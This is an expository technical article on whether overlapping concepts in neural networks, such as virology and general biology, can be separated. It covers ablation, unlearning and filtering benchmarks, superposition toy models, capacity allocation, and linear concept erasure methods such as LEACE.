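# Separating overlapping concepts in neural networks: when a shared region of parameters can be removed without erasing either concept

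## What it means to separate two concepts that share parameters

A neural network trained on ordinary text learns many subjects and stores them in the same set of parameters. Separating two of those subjects roughly means being able to remove one and leave the other working. This is easy to imagine for cooking and Latin grammar, which have little in common. Virology and general biology overlap far more, and separating them matters more because parts of virology would help someone build a biological weapon, while a model that knows no biology is of little use to a doctor or a student.

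Two concepts are hard to separate when they depend on the same abilities. To predict the text of a paper on influenza, a model needs to know genetics, molecular biology and how viruses enter cells. To predict the text of a biology textbook, it also needs genetics and molecular biology, along with other knowledge such as plant anatomy. Removing genetics and molecular biology to make the model worse at the influenza paper would therefore make it worse at the textbook too. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) describes the same problem with filtering training data. If a developer withholds only the text about weapons, the model may still work out enough about them from general biology, but withholding enough text to prevent this may make the model useless at biology.

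The drawing represents tasks and abilities, which are not labeled inside a network. Experiments are needed to find out whether its lines correspond to anything in the network that we could remove.

### Parameters, loss and ablation

A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The language models in the experiments below have between 26 million and 123 billion parameters. When a network processes text, it combines its parameters with the input to produce intermediate numbers called activations, which change with the input while the parameters stay fixed. A neuron is one position among the activations. Transformers, the usual design for language models, also contain attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another.

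Loss measures how badly the network predicts. For a language model it is the average, over the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A lower loss is better. If the loss rises by 0.4, the geometric mean of the probability given to the right token falls to about two thirds of what it was. Training changes the parameters in small steps that lower the loss. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a trained network, using a smaller and more specialised body of text.

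Ablation means disabling a region of the network and measuring what the rest can still do. For an attention head, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the plainest version: set the head's output to zero and subtract the accuracy of the damaged model from that of the intact one. Zero is a crude choice, because later layers may never have met it in training. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, therefore replace a head's output with the mean of the other heads in its layer. In terms of loss, the cost to concept A of removing a region R is

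$$D_A(R) = \ell_A(\text{network without } R) - \ell_A(\text{intact network}).$$

A network's parameters can be sorted into four groups by how removing them affects the loss on two concepts, A and B: those used for A only, B only, both, or neither. Removing parameters used for only one concept raises the loss on that concept and leaves the loss on the other about the same. Removing a shared region raises both losses, and removing parameters used for neither concept raises neither loss.

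This sorting is rough because it depends on how large a rise we decide to count and on the size of the region. A single neuron may look useless to both concepts even when the layer around it is vital to both. The amount of sharing also varies. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, identified the most important 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six large models. Tasks from the same domain, such as arithmetic and computer code, shared an average of 12.9% of these neurons, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Virology and general biology would presumably behave like tasks from one domain, though Han and colleagues studied language and kinds of reasoning, not school subjects.

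### Three aims that are easy to confuse

People who talk about removing what two concepts share may want quite different things.

| Aim | Loss on virology | Loss on general biology |
|---|---|---|
| Delete virology and keep biology | rises and stays up | unchanged |
| Delete the shared region and keep both | unchanged | unchanged |
| Delete the content they have in common | rises | rises |

A developer worried about weapons wants to delete virology and keep biology. Removing the parameters they share damages biology, but leaving them in preserves the genetics that any remaining virology knowledge relies on. A second goal is to delete the shared region and keep both subjects, which tests how the network is built. This succeeds if the network's performance on both subjects stays the same. A third goal is to delete the content the subjects have in common, which here means removing genetics wherever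 the network stores it. The network should then fail at the parts of both subjects that depend on genetics, but keep knowledge that doesn't, such as plant anatomy.

Suppose a researcher zeroes a region of parameters that appeared to be active for both virology and genetics, and the model's loss on each subject stays the same. The region was dispensable for both subjects, but zeroing it removed neither from the model.

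The best-known warnings about separation concern deleting an ability. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) concede that clean separation "may be impossible regardless of method" where unwanted abilities overlap heavily with wanted ones. Cloud and colleagues also concede that removing one ability may necessarily harm others that depend on it. Both points may well be right, but a network can hold the same ability in more than one place, so a particular set of shared parameters could still be dispensable.

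### Four kinds of overlap

"Overlap" is ambiguous because two concepts can overlap in the data, in the abilities their tasks require, in the activations, or in the parameters.

Two concepts overlap in the data when a model learns both from the same documents. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some French from occasional French phrases in its English training pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, use this case to argue that short passages matter. One of their sample documents is about hydroponic farming and mentions salmonella. Labels usually miss this kind of overlap. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, gave each Wikipedia article only the topic that a classifier scored highest, so a model could still learn biology from an article labeled only as medicine.

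Tasks can also require the same abilities without sharing any data. Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it, on only the handwritten digits 0–4 or only 5–9. It could also rebuild the digits left out of training with little error. Filtering the training data could not have prevented this, because the data already contained none of those digits.

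Two concepts overlap in a network's activations when texts about them produce similar activation patterns, and in its parameters when the network uses the same parameters for both. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) defines entanglement as the degree to which two domains share representations, processing pathways or parameters. This definition covers what happens inside the network and excludes the data and the tasks.

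Overlap in parameters is poor evidence of overlap in abilities, and the reverse is also true. Tasks in the same domain tend to share vocabulary, so the shared neurons that Han and colleagues found might have reflected only shared words. They checked this with GPT-2, which can represent the meanings of the words but does no better than chance on their reasoning tasks. GPT-2 showed a division between language and everything else but no finer divisions among kinds of reasoning, which suggests that vocabulary alone does not explain the pattern in the larger models. A network could also, in principle, learn genetics twice, once for each subject, and store the same ability in two sets of parameters with none in common.

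### Why activity does not show need

A region that is active on both virology and biology does not necessarily matter to both. Wang and colleagues point out that a strongly active neuron may respond to several unrelated things, it may be inhibitory, or later attention heads may filter out its contribution. They instead measure importance by how much performance drops when a mask suppresses the neurons, testing on images that were not used to choose them. Similarly, an earlier paper on image classifiers, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), reports that most neurons have little effect on accuracy, and that how selectively a neuron responds is a poor predictor of how much its removal hurts performance.

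More careful rankings need the same check. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) tests one by zeroing the 10% of neurons that rank highest for a domain and, for comparison, the same number of low-ranking neurons. Removing the high-ranking neurons caused large losses on the matching tasks, while removing the low-ranking ones caused small losses, so the high-ranking neurons were necessary. But each domain's set included neurons shared with other domains, and the result does not show how much of the damage came from removing those.

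Ablation can also mislead. If removing a region has no effect, another part of the network may have compensated for the loss. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) attributes the difference between what single neurons do and what networks do to this kind of redundancy. If performance collapses, it may be because the rest of the network was trained with the region present and doesn't work properly without it.

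Cloud and colleagues saw such a collapse when they steered the learning of 20 virology-related tokens towards a small region of a language model and then deleted that region. Loss rose by 1.69 on a set of hazardous-biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages. After 32 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary pages and another 20 on two of the biology texts, the remaining increases were 0.18 on the biology texts and 0.03 on the ordinary pages. Nearly all of the damage to general ability was temporary disruption that brief fine-tuning could repair.

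### When a shared region might be dispensable

There are four hypotheses about when a region that seems to serve two concepts could be deleted without losing either one. Each needs to be tested on the network in question.

The region may be active on both concepts, for one of the reasons above, without affecting the result for either. Strictly speaking, it is then not a shared region and belongs with the parameters that neither concept depends on. Removing it should harm performance no more than removing an equal number of unimportant neurons, even when other regions are also removed.

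A shared region may also be removable without erasing either concept because each concept has a copy of the shared content elsewhere. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites a finding that ablating two neurons together often does more harm than the sum of the harms from ablating each alone, as one would expect if the two were redundant. Removing a region that has a copy does no harm unless the copy is removed too, so an experiment that removes only the region cannot distinguish it from a region that does nothing.

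A third possibility is that each concept has parameters of its own that suffice without any copy of the shared region. The model might do virology tasks using facts about particular viruses, and biology tasks using parameters that virology never uses, so the shared general machinery would help with both but be necessary for neither. Deleting virology's own parameters after removing the shared region should then hurt virology and leave biology intact. Of the four possibilities, this is the most useful to a developer who wants to remove virology, because it would allow that as well. It is also easy to mistakenly conclude that a model fits this description, because one that has memorised enough facts could pass a narrow test and fail on a new question.

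Finally, the rest of the network may have learned to work without the region. Two refinements of gradient routing, a training method in which chosen data update only chosen parameters, encourage this. Shilov and colleagues set the removable parameters to zero on a portion of the ordinary text, so the model has to make its predictions with the remaining parameters. Roland and colleagues switch a removable module on at random for some of the general text, so that the core learns to work both with and without it. In both designs, the removable part is meant for one concept, and the network is trained without it on other data. For a region that serves two concepts, the network would have to be trained without it on data for both, and this would presumably work by encouraging the copies or self-sufficient parts just described.

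Fine-tuning after the deletion is a weaker substitute because, if both concepts recover, it can be hard to tell whether they survived the deletion or the network relearned them.

### Scoring a removal

Experiments on deleting one concept while keeping its neighbour measure the model's loss on several bodies of text. Wybitul and colleagues divide Wikipedia into a forget set of biology articles, about 3.7% of the training tokens; an adjacent set on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment; and a retain set of everything else. They report how much each model's loss changes from its value before the removal. The adjacent set is the hardest to protect because it is closest to the forget set and their unlearning methods train only on the forget and retain sets.

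Forget loss has no natural target, because a network that outputs noise has a very high loss on virology and on everything else. Data filtering supplies a reference, which is the forget loss of another model trained from scratch without the forget set. Wybitul and colleagues stop unlearning once the forget loss is slightly above that of a filtered model, because they take any further rise to be general degradation. The reference depends on how much the filter removes. Shilov and colleagues use two filters, a weak one that removes only biology and a strict one that also removes the adjacent topics.

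Filtering a concept out of the training data can also damage related concepts. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the documents that looked most medical, up to a fifth of all training tokens. In their largest model, of about a billion parameters, loss rose by 1.27 on medical questions and 0.44 on biology questions compared with an unfiltered model. Loss on general questions changed by only 0.03. Nothing had been removed from the network itself, so the missing documents alone caused the harm to biology. Requiring no damage at all to related concepts may therefore be a stricter standard than filtering itself meets.

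The same rise in loss can also mean different things on different texts, so Roland and colleagues convert loss into training effort. They find how far into its training an ordinary model reached the same loss as the tested model, and divide that by the length of the full training run. A score of 1 means that the tested model does as well as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.6 means that it does as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Using a similar scale, Rathi and Radford found that their largest model trained with medical tokens filtered out was no better at medical text than an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute.

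A high forget loss can mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model has only stopped showing it. The relearning test addresses this by briefly fine-tuning the model on the forget set. Shilov and colleagues counted the steps until biology loss returned to the level of an ordinary model. It took 50 steps after RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished network's representations of the forget set. The weakly filtered model took 325 steps, while the strictly filtered model and the model from which they had deleted a dedicated region each took 350. RMU had evidently left most of the biology in place. Filtered models also relearn when given enough text, so how a model compares with them matters more than whether it recovers. The amount of fine-tuning text ranges from two texts in Cloud and colleagues' work to about 92 million tokens for the slowest models here, so step counts from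 different papers cannot be compared directly.

A network can be slower to learn a subject than one that was never shown the documents removed by filtering. Glarou and Jaggi also trained models on filtered text while regularly taking steps that increased the loss on medical text. The largest of these models needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match an ordinary model on such papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. Very slow relearning may therefore be a sign of active obstruction as much as of thorough removal.

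A test of whether a shared region can be deleted while keeping both concepts uses two retain sets and no forget set, and the loss on both sets should stay the same. It is harder to show that the model was using the region before the deletion. One way is to remove the region together with its suspected copies and check that the model loses both concepts.

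## How a network divides its capacity between related concepts

A layer's number of dimensions is the number of activations it produces for each token. Layers in Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, have 3,072 dimensions, and those in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B have 8,192. A text can have far more properties than a layer has dimensions, such as being in French, mentioning a dog or describing how a virus enters a cell. Researchers call a property that a network represents a feature, and many features seem to correspond to directions in the space of activations.

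A concept such as virology involves many features, so virology and general biology can overlap in two ways. Both may use the same feature, such as one for genetics. A feature used only in virology may also have a direction close to the direction of a feature used only in the rest of biology. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how close they are. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite.

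A network can read or change one feature without disturbing another if their directions are orthogonal. But a space with m dimensions has at most m mutually orthogonal directions, so if a network represents more than m features in that space, some of their directions must overlap. This is called superposition.

### A network small enough to inspect

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in a very small network. It squeezes the values of n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

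$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Here x holds the true feature values, h is the compressed version and x′ is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that the network gives to feature i. The output for one feature is therefore

$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j + b_i\Big).$$

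The first term is the feature itself. The sum is interference from other features whose directions overlap with this one. A negative bias b can cancel small amounts of interference.

The inputs are artificial. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a high S makes the features sparse. The loss is the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ for each feature:

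$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the network 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were almost always active, the network used one dimension for each of the five most important features and dropped the other 15. When the features were active less often, the network also stored some of the less important ones by letting their directions overlap, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. A version of the network without the ReLU never stored more than five features.

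Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, which shows why sparsity matters. Suppose two features, a and b, are each either 0 or 1, and there is one dimension to store them in. The network can store a as +1 and b as −1, so that h = a − b. Then ReLU(h) recovers a and ReLU(−h) recovers b, except when both are present, because they cancel and both outputs are 0. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, the expected squared error is 2p². Storing only a and always outputting 0 for b gives an error of p. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it. Sharing gives a lower error whenever p is below one half.

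A feature can thus get its own dimension, share one, or be dropped. To find the boundaries between these outcomes, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. They varied how often both features were active and how important the second was, from a tenth to ten times the importance of the first. When the features were common, the more important one took the dimension and the other was dropped. They shared the dimension when they were rare and similar in importance. The changes between outcomes were abrupt.

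### Which features overlap with which

Geometry sets a minimum for the total overlap between directions. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of n(n − m)/m on the sum of squared cosines over all ordered pairs of distinct directions. Five directions in two dimensions must have a total of at least 7.5, or an average of at least 0.375 per pair. The bound does not determine which pairs overlap most. This is the important question for virology and biology because it affects whether tampering with a virology feature would disturb biology or some unrelated subject.

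Elhage and colleagues studied how a network divides its capacity between related concepts by training small networks on sets of correlated features. The features in a set were always all zero or all active together, but their values varied independently. When a network had room, it learned to represent the features in a set in orthogonal directions. In a larger network with two sets, the directions within each set were nearly orthogonal even though the network as a whole was in superposition. The overlap was mostly between features from different sets.

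This makes sense because two features that share a dimension interfere whenever they occur together, so sharing causes little interference between features that rarely do. If language models followed the same pattern, virology features would overlap mainly with features from subjects that seldom appear alongside virology, and removing virology knowledge would do fairly little damage to general biology.

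The pattern changes when there is less room. If correlated features cannot all be orthogonal, training tends to place them side by side, because leakage from one then adds to another that is probably active anyway. In opposite directions they would cancel. With less room still, they merge. Elhage and colleagues showed this with three correlated pairs of features in two dimensions. When the features were very sparse, the six directions formed a hexagon with the members of each pair next to each other. As the features became more common, the members of each pair moved together until they shared one direction. For a pair a and b, the network then stored only

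$$h = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

and discarded the difference, (a − b)/√2. The sum reduces the loss more than either feature alone, so it is the best single number to keep.

### Why a merged pair stays merged

Suppose that a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 in one input, and that both are 0.5 in another. In both cases h is about 0.71. Later layers receive the same number, so no readout, however complicated, can distinguish the two inputs. The best guess for both features is 0.5. Deleting the direction removes both features, and no other direction in that layer holds only a or only b.

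If a and b had directions 10 degrees apart in a plane containing no other concepts, a linear calculation could recover both exactly, although any noise would make the result much worse. A merged pair can't be separated this way, because the network has discarded the information that distinguished the two concepts.

The information that distinguishes two merged concepts may still exist elsewhere. In the toy model, a and b arrive as separate, labeled inputs, so one could block a before it reaches the merged direction. An earlier layer of a language model might also keep two features separate that a later layer merges, though someone would have to find them. Further training could teach the network the difference again if it had enough capacity and the necessary data.

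### Capacity as a fraction of a dimension

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. They define the capacity of feature i as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

where the sum runs over all features, including i. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name of dimensionality, as Shi and colleagues show. It lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities of all the features add up to no more than the number of dimensions.

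When two features have directions of length 1 and there are no other features, each feature's capacity is 1/(1 + cos²θ), where θ is the angle between the directions. At a cosine of 0.64, for example, the capacity is 1/(1 + 0.64²) = 1/1.4096, or about 0.71.

| Two directions of length 1 | Cosine | Capacity of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Partly overlapping | 0.64 | 0.71 | 1.42 |
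| Identical | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Opposite | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The partly overlapping pair spans two dimensions but has a total capacity of only 1.42. By this measure, it leaves more than half a dimension unused, which training would normally use if no other factor were involved.

The capacity formula squares the cosine, so two features with identical directions get the same score as two with opposite directions. A network with a ReLU can recover features with opposite directions when only one of them is present, but it can never tell apart features with identical directions. A capacity of one half therefore shows that two features share a dimension, but not whether they can be separated. Shi and colleagues similarly caution that capacity describes only the geometry, and does not determine how accurately a network can recover a feature or whether it uses the feature at all.

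### How training decides who gets the capacity

Scherlis and colleagues treat the allocation as a budgeting problem. The total capacity is limited, and giving a feature more of it never increases the loss. A feature's marginal benefit is how much the loss falls when the feature gets slightly more capacity. If one feature has a higher marginal benefit than another, moving some capacity to it lowers the total loss. At the optimum, all features with a capacity between 0 and 1 therefore have the same marginal benefit, λ. A feature gets a full dimension to itself if its marginal benefit is still above λ at a capacity of 1, and it gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is below λ even at 0.

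A network benefits from splitting a dimension between two features only if returns diminish, meaning that the first half of the dimension is worth more to a feature than the second. If returns increase, giving one feature the whole dimension is better than giving two features half each.

They solve this exactly for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, using fewer neurons than there are features. The weight vᵢ is the importance of feature i. All features are independent and have the same kurtosis k, a measure that is high when a variable is usually near zero and occasionally large. For k above 3, the best allocation is

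$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The value of λ is whatever makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions.

Features that are active a fifth of the time, and take a random value from a range centred on zero when active, have a kurtosis of 9. Such a feature therefore gets its own dimension if its importance is above λ and nothing if it is below λ/4. Between those limits it shares dimensions with other features, and at an importance of λ/2 it gets a third of a dimension. If the features are active 60% of the time or more, their kurtosis is 3 or less and they don't share dimensions.

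The loss has one term for errors in the weights of individual features and another for interference between pairs of features. Higher kurtosis makes the first term count for more relative to the second, so the network can lower its loss by representing more features, even though this causes some interference.

If language models follow a similar rule, a genetics feature that helps to predict both virology papers and biology textbooks would probably have high importance and a good chance of getting its own dimension. Details about a rare virus would be more likely to share dimensions with other features. That would be awkward for a developer who wants to delete this specialised knowledge, because it would be the most entangled with other knowledge. But Scherlis and colleagues assume independent features, so their result doesn't show whether the rare details would share dimensions with other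 biology or with something unrelated.

### Related features in real text

Real features are correlated in more complicated ways than the pairs in the toy model. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, tested what difference this makes by training the same kind of small network on word occurrences from Wikipedia. They took 10,000 frequent words, divided the text into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs, and recorded which words appeared in each block. The network had to compress this record and reconstruct it. Each word is a feature, so the features are known in advance.

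Related words ended up with overlapping directions, which helped the network reconstruct them. "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas", and this was usually correct because the two words often appear together. The effect was clearest for words associated with the Beatles. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network hardly reconstructed it at all. In 81% of the blocks that contained the word, the surrounding words made the reconstruction better than it was in isolation. The ReLU and a negative bias kept the network from outputting "Beatles" in most blocks where only the related words appeared.

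This seems to contradict the finding that correlated features become orthogonal when there is room. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. In real text, a few underlying patterns account for much of the variation in which words occur, so a network can reconstruct many words from a few shared directions. The artificial pairs had no such pattern across the whole dataset. Discarding each direction lost substantial information, so the two members of a pair became indistinguishable.

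Concepts from real text can therefore overlap in a network without merging. None of the twelve months had a direction orthogonal to the others, but a linear readout still accounted for 98% of the variance in whether they occurred (R² = 0.98). In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout accounted for at least half of the variance for the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with the ReLU.

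How much related concepts overlap also depends on the network's size and how it is trained. Words formed distinct clusters by meaning in a network with 200 dimensions, but weaker ones with 800. When Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a common training penalty on large parameters, the clusters returned at the larger size. Shared directions need smaller parameters in total than separate ones, so the penalty favours sharing even when the network has more room. Different groups of related features can separate at different sizes. When they enlarged the network further, the months became nearly orthogonal while Roman numerals still overlapped.

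### Measurements inside language models

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) looked for overlapping features in the two Llama models mentioned above in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*. They constructed 32 directions for qualities such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, each by averaging the differences between the activations for the two words in ten pairs of antonyms. They compared these directions with a survey in which about 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on the same qualities.

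The directions overlapped considerably, and directions for qualities that people associate with each other tended to have higher cosines. Three dimensions accounted for more than 45% of the variance among the 32 directions in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one. If the directions had been orthogonal, any three would have accounted for about 9%.

Kozlowski and Boutyline also added one of the directions to a word's activations and asked the model to rate the word on the other qualities. Adding the beauty direction to "piano", for instance, would tend to make the model rate it as softer. The size of these side effects followed the cosine between the two directions. The side effects were much smaller in the 70B model, but so were the intended effects, so the larger model may be less affected by this kind of change rather than represent the qualities more separately.

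An earlier study suggests that forcing such directions apart loses some information about meaning. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) examined the vectors that represent individual tokens at the input of Google's Gemma 3 models. When they applied whitening, which removes the correlations between dimensions across the whole vocabulary, average agreement with human ratings fell by about 20%. At least some of the overlap evidently reflected what the words mean. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls this structural interference and distinguishes it from incidental interference, which arises when unrelated features have to share limited space.

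These results favour the view that related features share directions in language models, but the evidence is narrow. Soft–hard and beautiful–ugly are general qualities that apply to almost anything, whereas virology includes thousands of specific facts. Those facts could be well separated even if the general features they depend on are not.

Estimates of overlap also depend on how researchers look for features. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares 22 directions for closely related features, which respond to words beginning with "a" or with particular pairs of letters such as "ac". The median cosine between them was 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 directions and 0.008 in one of 131,072. The dictionaries also differed in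 another training setting, and positive and negative cosines can offset each other in a median. Even so, a single dictionary is too little evidence to conclude that two features are entangled or separate.

### How far the toy results carry over

The toy models show that training can produce overlap when features are sparse and dimensions are scarce. They are a much less reliable guide to the exact form of that overlap, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The form varies even among toy models. In those of Elhage and colleagues, features often divide into small groups and interfere only within their group. In the network of Scherlis and colleagues, all the features that share capacity belong to one large group, so changing one could affect many more.

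Both models also have a single compressed layer and a list of features chosen in advance, whereas a language model has many layers and nobody has a complete list of its features. Two features that overlap in one layer may be separate in the next. A direction in the activations also differs from a region of parameters, because each direction depends on many parameters, any of which can contribute to many other directions.

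A network large enough to keep related concepts apart may still not do so. Shi and colleagues describe work in which single neurons came to respond to several features even though every feature could have had its own dimension. Random starting values had happened to assign several features to the same neuron, and they stayed there throughout training.

Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose a more general reason in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*. A gradient is the direction in which training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on a piece of text. They suggest that when different examples have gradients in common, training arrives at a common solution, and that this is how language models learn things that generalise. If so, virology papers and biology textbooks would both push the network towards the same mechanism for genetics, however many spare dimensions it had.

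## Removing a direction that two concepts share

If two related concepts have overlapping directions in a layer, someone trying to separate them could delete either one concept's direction or only what the two directions share. The results are very different, as a small example shows.

### Two vectors with a common part

Suppose that a layer has three dimensions and represents virology by the vector a and the rest of biology by the vector b:

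$$a = (0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0), \qquad b = (0.8,\ 0,\ 0.6)$$

Both vectors have length 1. They share the direction s = (1, 0, 0), which might stand for genetics, and each also has a part that the other lacks. Their cosine is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the angle between them is about 50 degrees.

Projecting out a direction v of length 1 means subtracting the part of an activation vector h that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

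Projecting out a turns a into zero and b into b − 0.64a = (0.288, −0.384, 0.6). The squared length of b falls from 1 to 0.59, a loss of 41%. For any two vectors of length 1, this loss is the square of their cosine, so at a cosine of 0.1 it is only 1%.

Projecting out s leaves a as (0, 0.6, 0) and b as (0, 0, 0.6). Each loses 64% of its squared length, so this harms biology more than deleting virology did, without erasing virology. However, the remainders are orthogonal, so a virology readout along what remains of a picks up no biology. In the intact layer, measuring virology by taking the dot product with a also picks up 0.64 of any biology present.

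Another option is to project out only the part of a that lies outside b, which is a − 0.64b. This leaves b unchanged and turns a into 0.64b, so later layers process a virology text as a weaker biology text. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) applies this idea to image generators and proves that any vector in the span of the retained concepts stays exactly the same. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) uses the same construction because a projection based on the erased concept alone can also remove what it shares with others. But this protection leaves the shared part in place. If a lies in the span of the retained concepts, there is nothing to project out, so the method erases nothing.

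| Direction projected out | Squared length left of a | Squared length left of b | Cosine afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.59 | undefined |
| s | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| a − 0.64b | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |

### What noise does to the remainders

Real activations also contain interference from other features. Suppose this interference acts like random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each dimension. A readout must distinguish a at full strength from a absent, with b absent throughout and both cases equally likely. In the intact layer, the best readout is wrong 0.6% of the time. Projecting out s reduces the signal's length to 0.6 but leaves the noise in the remaining dimensions unchanged, so the best readout is then wrong 6.7% of the time. Scaling the activations back up would not help, because it would scale up the noise equally.

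Orthogonal remainders are easier to tell apart only in a limited sense. If exactly one of a and b is present, deleting the shared direction doesn't make it easier to tell which. The two vectors differ only in dimensions that the projection doesn't change, so the distance between them stays at 0.85 and the best readout still confuses them 1.7% of the time.

Deleting the shared direction can help when both concepts vary in strength and later layers use the simple readout along a. The deletion removes the interference from b, but restoring a to its original scale multiplies the noise by 1/0.6, or 1.67. The deletion is worthwhile if the typical strength of b is more than about twice the noise. A better readout of the intact layer, along a − 0.64b, also ignores b and multiplies the noise by only 1.30. Deleting a direction can't add information, so at best it compensates for a poor readout in later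 layers.

If the shared direction s is active only as a part of a and b, its strength can be worked out from the two remainders, and removing it only adds noise. But s may also vary independently, for example with how much genetics a virology text contains. Removing s would then erase that information from this layer. The network could still recognise both kinds of text without the genetics they have in common, so testing only whether it recognises the topic would wrongly suggest that both concepts were intact.

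The damage grows with c, the length of the shared part in each vector, which is 0.8 in the example. Projecting out a removes a fraction c⁴ of b's squared length, and projecting out s removes a fraction c² of each vector's squared length.

| c | Cosine | Loss to b from removing a | Loss to each from removing s | Noise multiplier after removing s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 6% | 25% | 1.15 |
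| 0.8 | 0.64 | 41% | 64% | 1.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 81% | 90% | 3.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | no signal left |

In the last row, neither concept has a part of its own, so removing the shared direction erases both. This happens when a network merges two correlated features.

### Erasing a concept from every linear readout

In a trained network, nobody knows the vectors a and b in advance, so a researcher has to use labelled texts to estimate what to remove. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly what must be removed to stop every linear readout from recovering the label.

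Let x be the activation vector and z the label, which might be 1 for virology texts and 0 for all others. A linear readout predicts z from a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The activations "linearly guard" the label if, for every convex loss, no linear readout has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Convex losses include squared error and the usual loss for training classifiers.

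Belrose and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to two simpler ones. The mean activation vector must be the same for every label, and every activation must have zero covariance with the label. The proof uses the fact that, for a convex loss, a linear readout does at least as well on each label's mean activation vector as on the individual activations. If these means are all equal, the readout gets the same input for every label, so it makes the same prediction for all of them.

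A linear map P changes the covariance between activations and label from Σ_xz to PΣ_xz, so it erases the label exactly when

$$P\,\Sigma_{xz} = 0.$$

For a yes-or-no label, Σ_xz is a single vector that points along the difference between the means of the two groups. P must send this vector to zero, but the condition leaves open what P does to everything else. LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, is the map that meets the condition while changing the activations as little as possible on average:

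$$P_{\text{LEACE}} = I - W^{+}\,\Pi\,W$$

Here W whitens the activations, which gives every direction the same variance. Π projects onto the whitened covariance WΣ_xz, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula assumes the activations have a mean of zero. Otherwise, one subtracts the mean first and adds it back afterwards.

The whitening lets LEACE use the remaining activations to estimate part of what it removes. Suppose two activations each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and only the first covaries with the label. An orthogonal projection sets the first activation to zero, for a mean squared change of 1. LEACE replaces it with 0.8 times the second, the best linear estimate, for a mean squared change of 0.36. The replacement gives a linear readout no information about the label, because the second activation doesn't covary with the label. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE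 reduces to simple projection, as used in the two-vector example, when the activations are already white and have a mean of zero.

Belrose and colleagues tested this on BERT, an earlier language model from Google, using short biographies labelled by gender and profession. After they erased gender from the last layer, a linear classifier could predict it no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting the profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

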